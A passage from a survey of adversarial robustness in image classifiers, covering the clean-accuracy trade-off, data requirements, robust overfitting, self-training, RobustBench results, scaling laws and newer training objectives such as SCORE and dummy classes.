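### Two curves of accuracy against data size

Two research groups measured how the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training changes with the number of training images, and they drew opposite conclusions.

| | Tsipras and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues |
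|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Norm | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, with ε up to 2/255 |
| Training batches | Altered images only | Half altered, half unaltered |
| Range | Subsets up to the full training set | 1,250 to 50,000 images |
| Effect with few images | Clean accuracy rises, mainly on MNIST | Clean accuracy falls the most |
| Effect with all images | Clean accuracy falls | Clean accuracy falls the least |

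Tsipras and colleagues attributed the early benefit to data augmentation. When images are scarce, altered copies teach the network to ignore changes that shouldn't affect its answer. They took the later loss as support for a trade-off that persists even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues found a shrinking gap, which they saw as a sign that the trade-off could disappear.

The two sets of results agree where they are easiest to compare. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, ε = 2/255 and half of each batch altered, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points for Tsipras and colleagues and by 1.9 points for Raghunathan and colleagues. Only Tsipras and colleagues tested MNIST. The results conflict on small subsets of CIFAR-10, which may be due to the different networks, budgets and batches. The benefit that Tsipras and colleagues saw on those subsets was also weaker than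 on MNIST.

Theory allows either pattern. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that extra data can widen the gap between robust and standard models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds, according to Raghunathan and colleagues' summary, that the gap under a weak adversary first grows with more data and then shrinks to nothing, but never closes under an adversary strong enough to change the true answer. A gap that grows and then shrinks could explain both experiments' curves if it peaked at a different dataset size in each, but that paper checked this pattern only on simulated data. Neither group trained on more labelled images than the standard datasets contain, so both were extrapolating when they wrote about unlimited data.

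### How many examples robust learning needs

A shortage of data affects robust accuracy more directly. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same variance in every feature.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 in the positive class, the opposite mean in the negative class, and a standard deviation of 4. The learner reverses the sign of every negative example, averages all its examples and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each feature by 0.5.

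| Training examples | Average margin | Attacker's largest shift | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,500 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 10,100 | Nearly 100% | About 50% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6,500 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A model trained on one example has very noisy individual weights. On an ordinary input, the errors in these weights mostly cancel, but an attacker can change the input so that they add up. Training on more examples makes the weights less noisy, which leaves the attacker less error to exploit.

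Schmidt and colleagues proved that this need for data is general. With d features and a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4), one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. Robust learning needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, once ε is large enough that one example no longer suffices. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method has an expected robust error close to one half, because the class means remain uncertain and a single small shift can make the two classes indistinguishable to any method trained only on those examples.

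In this model, the shortage of data lowers robust accuracy but not clean accuracy. This helps explain the wide gaps between training and test robustness that Yang and colleagues measured, but it does not by itself explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. When every feature is +1 or −1, rounding undoes the attack, as in Nakkiran's first construction, and one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

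The extra need for data can be much larger than √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses data much like Nakkiran's second construction, where the label is an arbitrary function of random bits and one tiny feature reveals the label but can be erased. Nakkiran's function was hard to compute, whereas here the learner lacks information, because each training example gives the function's value for only one combination of bits. With 22 bits there are about 4.2 million combinations, so a learner with 50,000 examples has seen at most 1.2% of them and must guess the rest. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. This limit depends on the function having no pattern to learn.

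Prach and Lampert looked for similar tiny features in CIFAR-10. They used principal components, which are directions in the space of images ordered by how much the data varies along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on what remained classified 85% of test images correctly. Robust networks cannot use such small features. When the researchers kept the top 16 directions and the low-variation ones but removed those in between, standard accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%, compared with a robust accuracy of 62% on complete images.

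These robust accuracies are certified, meaning the network's design guarantees that no alteration of ℓ2 length up to 36/255 changes the answer. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about five points with each doubling of the training set. More computation without more images helped much less. At five points per doubling, going from 62% to 92% would take six doublings, or 3.2 million images, and probably more, because the gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

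### Guarantees for every distribution

Two theoretical papers, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), appear to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. They independently prove that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning if the family of models includes a perfectly robust one. The number needed is proportional to the family's VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way) divided by the target error. Hanneke and Shaeiri also prove a matching result for families with no perfectly robust model.

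The results are compatible because they concern different distributions. The 2026 guarantees cover the hardest distribution for a given family of classifiers, where even ordinary learning needs many examples. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which ordinary learning is exceptionally easy. Linear classifiers on 10,000 features have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the general guarantee requires at least thousands of examples, while ordinary learning needed ten in the Gaussian example above.

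The guarantees also don't apply to a single adversarially trained model. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that choosing one model with the lowest robust error on the training set can fail no matter how much data there is. The new methods train many robust models on random samples of the training data and take a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version keeps each example with probability one half. If the vote is wrong on an altered version of an example that was left out, many of the models trained without that example must be wrong on the altered version, while every model trained with it is right. Counting how often this can happen gives an upper limit on the number of examples where the vote is wrong.

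The vote can require many models. Montasser proved that for some families with VC dimension V, a method that trains fewer than 2^(V+1) − 1 robust models can fail even with unlimited data. Both proofs assume that each model minimises robust error exactly, which PGD training does not do. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggested testing whether similar voting would help real networks keep their robustness on new images.

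### Robust accuracy that falls during training

Training for longer on the same images can make a network less robust. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 and tracked robust accuracy on test images. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (at epoch 100) and ended at 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. In standard training, test performance usually keeps improving or levels off.

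The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, in per cent.

| Dataset | ε | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The decline was smaller under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, from 71.6% to 68.9%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curve but also lowered its peak, and it did not prevent the decline. Changing the size of the network did not prevent it either.

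These results change how the comparison between PGD training and TRADES should be read. Stopping early gave ordinary PGD training the same robust accuracy, to within a fraction of a point, as the 2019 paper had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Much of the lead that TRADES held over the 2017 network under PGD attacks therefore probably came from stopping at a better moment. (Rice and colleagues chose the best moment by looking at the test images, which flatters the early-stopped figures slightly.)

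They also tried penalizing large weights and two kinds of data augmentation, one that blanks out part of each image and one that blends pairs of images. None of these did better than early stopping alone. The only method that sometimes produced a more robust network was training with additional unlabelled images, though its results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

### Labelling extra images with a standard model

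In 2019, several groups turned to unlabelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part needs no labels, and neither did the penalty that Miyato and colleagues used in 2015.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a method called robust self-training:

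1. Train a standard model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the extra images.
3. Train a new model robustly on both sets.

They proved that in the Gaussian setting of Schmidt and colleagues, this needs only as many labels as ordinary learning does. With 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10, they raised robust accuracy more than five points above the previous best. On SVHN, they removed the labels from the dataset's own extra images and still came within one point of the gain from using the real labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images. Robust training therefore mostly needs more images, and their labels can be approximate.

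Those papers concentrated on robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression, robust self-training also recovers clean accuracy. Their version of the method considers only weights that fit the labelled data and give the same output under every allowed alteration. From these it picks the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting error is no larger than the standard model's, and an attack does not increase it (Theorem 2).

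In the three-feature example, if (1, 1, 0) is an allowed alteration of (0, 0, 1), the first two weights must again add up to 1. This time the method minimises w₁² + 10w₂², which penalises changing each weight according to how much its feature varies. This gives (10/11, 1/11) and reduces the error to 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 1 for standard training and 2.75 for the shortest weights. The unlabelled inputs help because they show which features vary most.

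On CIFAR-10, the same method reduced the loss of clean accuracy but did not eliminate it. The experiments used wide networks and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and measured robust accuracy under PGD attack.

| Training method | Extra unlabelled images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| PGD training | None | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | None | 84.0 | 55.4 |
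| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Stability penalty only | 500,000 | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training is most fairly compared with a standard model that also learns from the extra images. Its clean accuracy was 4.6 points lower than that model's with PGD training and 6.7 points lower with TRADES. Without extra images, the gaps were 7.9 and 11.2 points. This improvement required the labels from the standard model. Using the extra images only to penalise unstable predictions gave slightly lower clean accuracy than TRADES without them.

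Early stopping could account for much of the gain in robust accuracy. The figures for ordinary PGD training match those in the 2017 paper, and Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% with early stopping and no extra images, only 1.7 points below robust self-training with PGD, although the attacks and networks differ somewhat. Early stopping is less likely to explain the gain in clean accuracy, because none of the ordinary PGD runs at 8/255 described so far exceeded 87.3%.

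With a smaller network and a smaller perturbation budget (ε = 2/255), adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.63% to 92.69%. Robust self-training raised clean accuracy to 95.15%, above the standard network's, and raised robust accuracy from 77.87% to 83.50%. But the standard network was trained without the extra images, so the result does not show that robustness can be gained without losing accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabelled data could remove the trade-off completely.

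## What larger models and more data have done to the gap

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers increased the number of extra images they used to train robust CIFAR-10 networks from 500,000 to 300 million, nearly all of which came from image generators. Over that period, the best robust accuracy rose by 14 points, and the clean accuracy of the leading networks rose by 4. Robust networks still misclassify more unaltered images than standard ones do, especially on datasets with more classes.

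### CIFAR-10 results since 2018

The table gives selected results from RobustBench for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack or any other attack on the leaderboard. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
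|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| 2018 (PGD training) | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 (robust self-training) | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54 | 64.20 |
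| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The two 2020 networks come from the same paper and share an architecture, so comparing them gives the clearest measure of the effect of extra images. Adding real images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7 points.

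The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures in many small steps. These generators can learn from CIFAR-10's training images, and RobustBench lists the networks trained on their output as using no extra data. Image quality seems to matter more than quantity. In 2021, going from 1 million to 100 million generated images came with a gain of only 1.9 points in robust accuracy. In 2023, 50 million images from newer generators came with gains of about 4.5 points in both standard and robust accuracy. These networks come from different papers, so other changes in training may explain part of the difference.

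Larger networks also help when there are plenty of training images. With 100 million generated images, a ResNet-18 reached 87.35% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, while the much larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.74% and 66.10%.

### Claimed records after 2024

If networks were ranked by accuracy under AutoAttack alone, a different one would come first. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, raised the 2024 leader's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the method then lowered it to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. The same thing happened with an earlier network, whose accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08% under AutoAttack but fell to 68.94% under the adapted attack. MeanSparse therefore made these networks harder to attack by standard means without making them more robust.

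Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench still dated from 2024. Outside the leaderboard, Wang (2026) reported higher robust accuracy in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* by replacing the last layer of existing robust networks with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. This raised the 2024 leader's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

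Those figures aren't comparable with the leaderboard's, because Wang used a different set of attacks. The new layer also depends on the network's predictions for other images in the same batch, so a small change to one image can make the comparison examples change abruptly. Wang recognised that this obstructs gradient-based attacks and designed the tests to get around it, but the result needs to be tested with independent attacks before it counts as a record. Even if the figures are right, the method loses one point of clean accuracy for every 1.3 points of robustness it gains.

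### A formula for robust performance

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether robustness on CIFAR-10 depends only on scale. They trained 233 combinations of network and dataset, with networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and datasets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from network size and training set size.

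They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and 0 is a perfect match. Their seven generators ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of images and F for the FID, their main formula is

$$L(N, D, F) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{s}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{t}$$

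The other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the term with N, and more images shrink the term with D. The last term is the minimum loss, which only better images can lower. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula on some generators, and it accurately predicted the loss for two others. It fitted poorly when they included the worst generator, so they also tried a more complicated formula, which led to similar conclusions.

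The fitted minimum loss is 0.48 with perfect images and 0.56 with images that have an FID of 1.76. At that FID, training with 10²⁵ operations, thousands of times more than were used to train the best network, would lower the loss to 0.61. Most of the remaining possible improvement would then have to come from better images.

The formula also gives the best way to divide computation between parameters and images. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. With good images, ten times as much computation is best used for about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. By this standard, the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, 0.9 points higher than the record holder's, and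 its clean accuracy was almost the same (93.11%).

Their largest network was trained on 500 million samples, a mix of generated and CIFAR-10 images, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher than the 2023 record holder's, and its clean accuracy was 0.4 points higher.

### The predicted plateau

The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing and perfect images. Reaching human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. Running them on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 would take about 3,000 years. Splitting the computation evenly between network size and training data would mean training a network of about 11 trillion parameters on 11 trillion images.

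These are extrapolations across nearly nine orders of magnitude, from one dataset, one family of networks and one training method (TRADES with β = 5). The plateau also assumes a perfect generator, which doesn't exist, and no network on the leaderboard is close enough to 90% to test whether the plateau is real. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is best read as the compute needed if training continues with the 2024 recipe, since a better architecture or training method would follow a different curve.

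The study is less informative about the trade-off than about robustness. Its formula predicts the TRADES loss, and two networks with the same TRADES loss could have different clean accuracies, so we can't use the formula to determine whether the drop in clean accuracy would disappear with scale.

### When people also get attacked images wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining error came from the benchmark. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of those images and rated their confidence. The three people then classified the unaltered versions.

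On average, the people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. If they would have been right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 classified 44.12% of the 2,629 images correctly, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption. (These attacks targeted the network, so the figures do not show how robust either people or GPT-4 would be to attacks made against them.)

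The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters and the network chose the same wrong class. A "horse" might have become a convincing picture of something else, for example, and the benchmark would count the network's answer as an error. In the other invalid images, no object was clear.

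| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The study is small, and its design somewhat exaggerates the problem. The raters worked on the project. They also misjudged more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The network's corrected score is probably too high, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. Some of the 7,371 successes may no longer have fitted their labels either, and removing those would have lowered the score.

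*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal test of whether robust networks and people see the same things in such images. A lecture audience saw two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people saw a road in an altered picture of a house and a mountain in an altered picture of the sea, as the model did. The result fits the earlier study, but it is an anecdote because the test used only two images and limited the audience's choices.

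*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* found much weaker agreement on ImageNet classes. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, but this reveals little because the two networks gave opposite answers for each picture and only one could match a person's choice. Seventeen other robust networks provide a better test. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore share some, but not all, of people's judgements about ambiguous pictures.

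### What invalid images mean for the trade-off

Invalid attacked images make robust accuracy look too low, but they can't explain low clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered test images. In the 2019 split of robust error into natural and boundary error, they inflate only the boundary error. Removing them from a benchmark would shrink the gap between a network's clean and robust accuracy, but the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard networks would stay about the same.

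Invalid images could still contribute to the trade-off during training. If the training attack makes a horse look like a deer, and the network is still trained to output "horse", it learns from a wrong label. This would be a mild version of the conflict in the alternating-strip example, where a change within the budget alters the true class. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training attacks create invalid images, but they did not measure how much this reduces clean accuracy.

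The distances Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images do not rule this out, because an attacked image can look like another class without being close to any picture of that class in the dataset.

### ImageNet

According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench used no additional training data, so most of the progress on ImageNet has come from newer architectures, larger networks and longer training. RobustBench, the benchmark by Croce and colleagues, evaluates these models with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

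| Year | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | ResNet-50 | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56 | 29.22 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46 | 38.14 |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76 | 47.60 |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L, modified | 77.00 | 57.70 |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| 2023 | Swin-L with masked-image pretraining | 78.62 | 59.68 |

In 2019, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 14 points. The leading robust networks now classify clean images more accurately than the ResNet-50 with standard training did, though standard networks have improved too. XCiT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network.

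In a series of four ConvNeXt networks from the same paper, clean accuracy rose from 72.72% for the smallest to 77.00% for the largest, and robust accuracy rose from 49.46% to 57.70%. The 2023 Swin-L, with nearly 200 million parameters, trained for 300 epochs against a three-step PGD attack.

Masked-image pretraining, in which a network first learns to fill in hidden parts of images, gave the current leader almost no advantage over the other Swin-L. The leader's robust accuracy is 0.12 percentage points higher, a difference of six images if the test set has 5,000, as in the benchmark's example command.

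In Wang's tests, the new last layer raised the leading Swin-L's robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 78.5% to 78.0%. This is a better trade-off than on CIFAR-10, but the same doubts about the attacks apply.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Many practitioners take a network already trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked both accuracies during fine-tuning. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied instability in TRADES.) They took a vision transformer trained on 14 million images, fine-tuned it on unaltered images only, and attacked it every 50 training steps early on. The attack was 15-step PGD with ε = 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget.

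On Caltech-256, a dataset with 256 kinds of object, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, while robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. The pattern was similar across seven fine-tuning methods and five datasets, and robust accuracy always peaked in the first three epochs. Both accuracies rise early in fine-tuning because the network is still learning the task, but later gains in clean accuracy came with a loss of robustness.

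The best fine-tuning method depended on the dataset. The researchers compared methods by plotting the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy each one reached and measuring the area under the curve. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, BitFit, which updates only the constant terms in the network's layers, scored over 75% above the average. On Caltech-256, Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, scored highest, at 57.5% above the average.

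Li and colleagues explained the decline with the strong and weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. In their version, a fine-tuned classifier with d weak features and k updated weights reaches 99% accuracy if each weak feature has a mean of at least

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{d+k}}$$

The derivation treats the k updated weights as if they applied to new, independent features, when they apply to the same ones. It therefore doesn't show that updating more weights would let the network rely on even weaker features, which an attacker can reverse more easily. In the paper's example, updating every weight doubles it, which leaves every prediction unchanged, so the required mean stays at 2.33/√d. The argument therefore doesn't explain the measurements, though they don't depend on it.

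Stopping early would preserve some robustness, but 25% at such a small budget is far below what adversarial training achieves. Pretraining on ordinary images therefore doesn't remove the need for it.

### How much clean accuracy robust models still give up

The remaining gap depends on which standard model the robust model is compared with. The table below compares the top model on each RobustBench leaderboard with the most accurate standard model in Bunzel's survey. The last column gives Bunzel's average gap across all robust models whose exact architecture also has a published standard accuracy.

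| Benchmark | Robust accuracy of top model (%) | Its clean accuracy (%) | Best standard model (%) | Gap (points) | Average gap, same architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 84.97 | 95.54 | 99.50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 73.71 | 93.68 | 99.50 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 42.66 | 75.22 | 96.08 | 20.9 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 59.68 | 78.62 | 91.00 | 12.4 | 8.5 |

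Comparing robust models with the best standard model shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing robustness, but it overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. The 91% ImageNet model, CoCa, learned from far more images and text than ImageNet contains, while nearly all the robust models used ImageNet alone.

The same-architecture averages have the opposite weakness for judging the current gap, because they include models from as early as 2018. On CIFAR-10, the 2024 leader's clean accuracy is 1.7 points below the 95.34% of a smaller standard network of the same family, but that network was trained without generated images. In the 2019 experiments, a standard network trained with 500,000 extra images reached 96.4%, which is 2.7 points above the 2024 leader. A reasonable estimate for CIFAR-10 is therefore that, with equal data and similar design, the gap in clean accuracy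 between standard and robust models is now two or three points, down from about eight in 2017.

For CIFAR-100, Bunzel's broader average gap of 17.5 points, which includes approximate matches between architectures, is too high. It appears to compare some CIFAR-100 networks with a standard accuracy of 95.34%, the CIFAR-10 figure. The 14-point average avoids this mistake but is based on only ten models. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 5.5 points more than the best robust network, even though the robust network is larger and was trained on generated images.

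Some of the remaining loss in clean accuracy can be avoided without more data. MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of a standard and a robust network, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Compared with the top robust network, it gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses only 0.9 points of robust accuracy. On ImageNet, it has 58.50% robust accuracy and 81.48% clean accuracy, which is still 9.5 points below the best standard model.

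## Training objectives designed to lose less accuracy

Larger networks and more images raise both clean and robust accuracy. Many researchers have instead kept the network and data fixed and changed the training objective, based on different ideas about why clean accuracy falls. Higher clean accuracy alone is weak evidence for such a method, because a smaller β in TRADES also raises it. A new method is useful only if it improves both accuracies or loses much less robustness for the same gain in clean accuracy.

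### Targets that follow the true probabilities

PGD training pushes a network to give an altered image the same class probabilities as the original. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argued that this target is wrong because the true probabilities can change within the perturbation budget even when the most likely class does not. Suppose 90% of people would call an image a horse and 10% a deer, and an allowed alteration changes the shares to 70% and 30%. A network that outputs the true shares for both images has a KL divergence of 0.12 from its target on the altered one, so PGD training would push it away from the true probabilities.

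Their alternative is SCORE, the self-consistent robust error. Let p be the true class probabilities, q the network's, and D a measure of the difference between them:

$$R_{\text{PGD}} = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} D\big(p(x), q(x')\big), \qquad R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} D\big(p(x'), q(x')\big)$$

A network that reports the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero. Nobody knows p for altered photographs, so training can't minimise SCORE directly. But if D obeys the triangle inequality, D(p(x′), q(x′)) is at most D(p(x′), p(x)) + D(p(x), q(x′)), and it follows that

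$$|R_{\text{PGD}} - C| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{PGD}} + C$$

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. C depends only on the data. Early in training, lowering R_PGD lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once R_PGD is below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit, which Pang and colleagues offered as an explanation for robust overfitting.

The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. One alternative is the squared difference between the two lists of probabilities, whose square root does obey it. Making this replacement in TRADES on a ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and left accuracy under AutoAttack about the same (49.14% before and 49.44% after). In PGD training, the squared difference added one point of robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. These effects are small, but they are a better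 trade-off than adjusting β in TRADES gives.

The theory explains these results poorly, because plain distances satisfy the bound most directly but trained badly, and the paper proves a similar bound for the KL divergence itself. Squared error may help for a simpler reason. It can't exceed 2 however wrong the network is, while cross-entropy grows without limit, so images the network cannot learn to classify have less influence on training with squared error.

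Part of the reported gain may also come from β. When Pang and colleagues lowered β from 6 to 2 on a wide network trained with squared error and a million generated images, clean accuracy rose from 86.64% to 89.28% and robust accuracy fell by 0.65 points. Their main networks used a β of 3 or 4 and ranked among the best on RobustBench at the time, which gives the AutoAttack figures some outside confirmation. The researchers conceded that a shortage of training data can still cause a trade-off under their definition.

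### A separate class for attacked images

Wang and colleagues, who found that the same images fool networks trained in different ways, concluded that some attacked images are too hard to place in their original class. Their dummy-class method doubles the number of outputs. For CIFAR-10 a network has ten real classes and ten dummy ones, such as "cat" and "dummy cat". Training works as follows:

1. PGD makes an altered version of each image.
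2. The clean cat gets a label split between the two cat classes, with the larger share on "cat".
3. The altered cat gets a similar label with the larger share on "dummy cat".
4. The network minimises a weighted sum of the cross-entropy losses on the two images.

At test time, a prediction of "dummy cat" counts as "cat". The split labels matter, because a version that assigned clean images only to real classes and altered images only to dummy classes resisted PGD but failed against AutoAttack.

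Adding dummy classes to PGD training of a ResNet-18 appeared to raise clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. Adding them to TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points.

An outside team, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), then showed in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* that most of the apparent robustness was not real. AutoAttack is designed to make any other class score higher than the correct one. The easiest class to raise is the correct class's dummy partner, which the classifier then converts back into the correct answer. For example, if the scores are 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 3 for dog, lowering the cat score to 3.5 counts as a success for the attack, but the final answer is still "cat".

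Their attack lowers both cat scores together, with most of the effort on whichever is higher. The weight on the real class is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dummy cat}})}}$$

With c = 2, close to the value that worked best, the weight on "cat" starts at 0.88 in the example and drops to 0.27 once the score for "cat" has fallen to 3.5. The attack exceeded AutoAttack's success rate within three steps. Its longest version reduced the network's robust accuracy to 29.52%, about 17 points below the accuracy of a network trained with plain PGD and tested with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 25.20% to 10.55%.

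The method therefore gains clean accuracy but loses too much robustness in exchange. In the 2019 sweep on CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 0.2 had slightly higher clean accuracy than this method and about eight points more robust accuracy, though its robustness was measured with a weaker attack.

### Helper examples and oversized margins

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli introduced helper-based training in 2022. They held that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the training images than the budget requires, and that the excess costs clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes the method as TRADES with one more term:

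$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\, D(p\|\tilde p) + \gamma\, L\big(f(x+2\delta),\, \hat y\big)$$

Here δ is the alteration that the attack found, and x + 2δ is the helper example, which is twice as far from the image x as x + δ is. The helper example's label ŷ is the class that a standard network predicts for x + δ.

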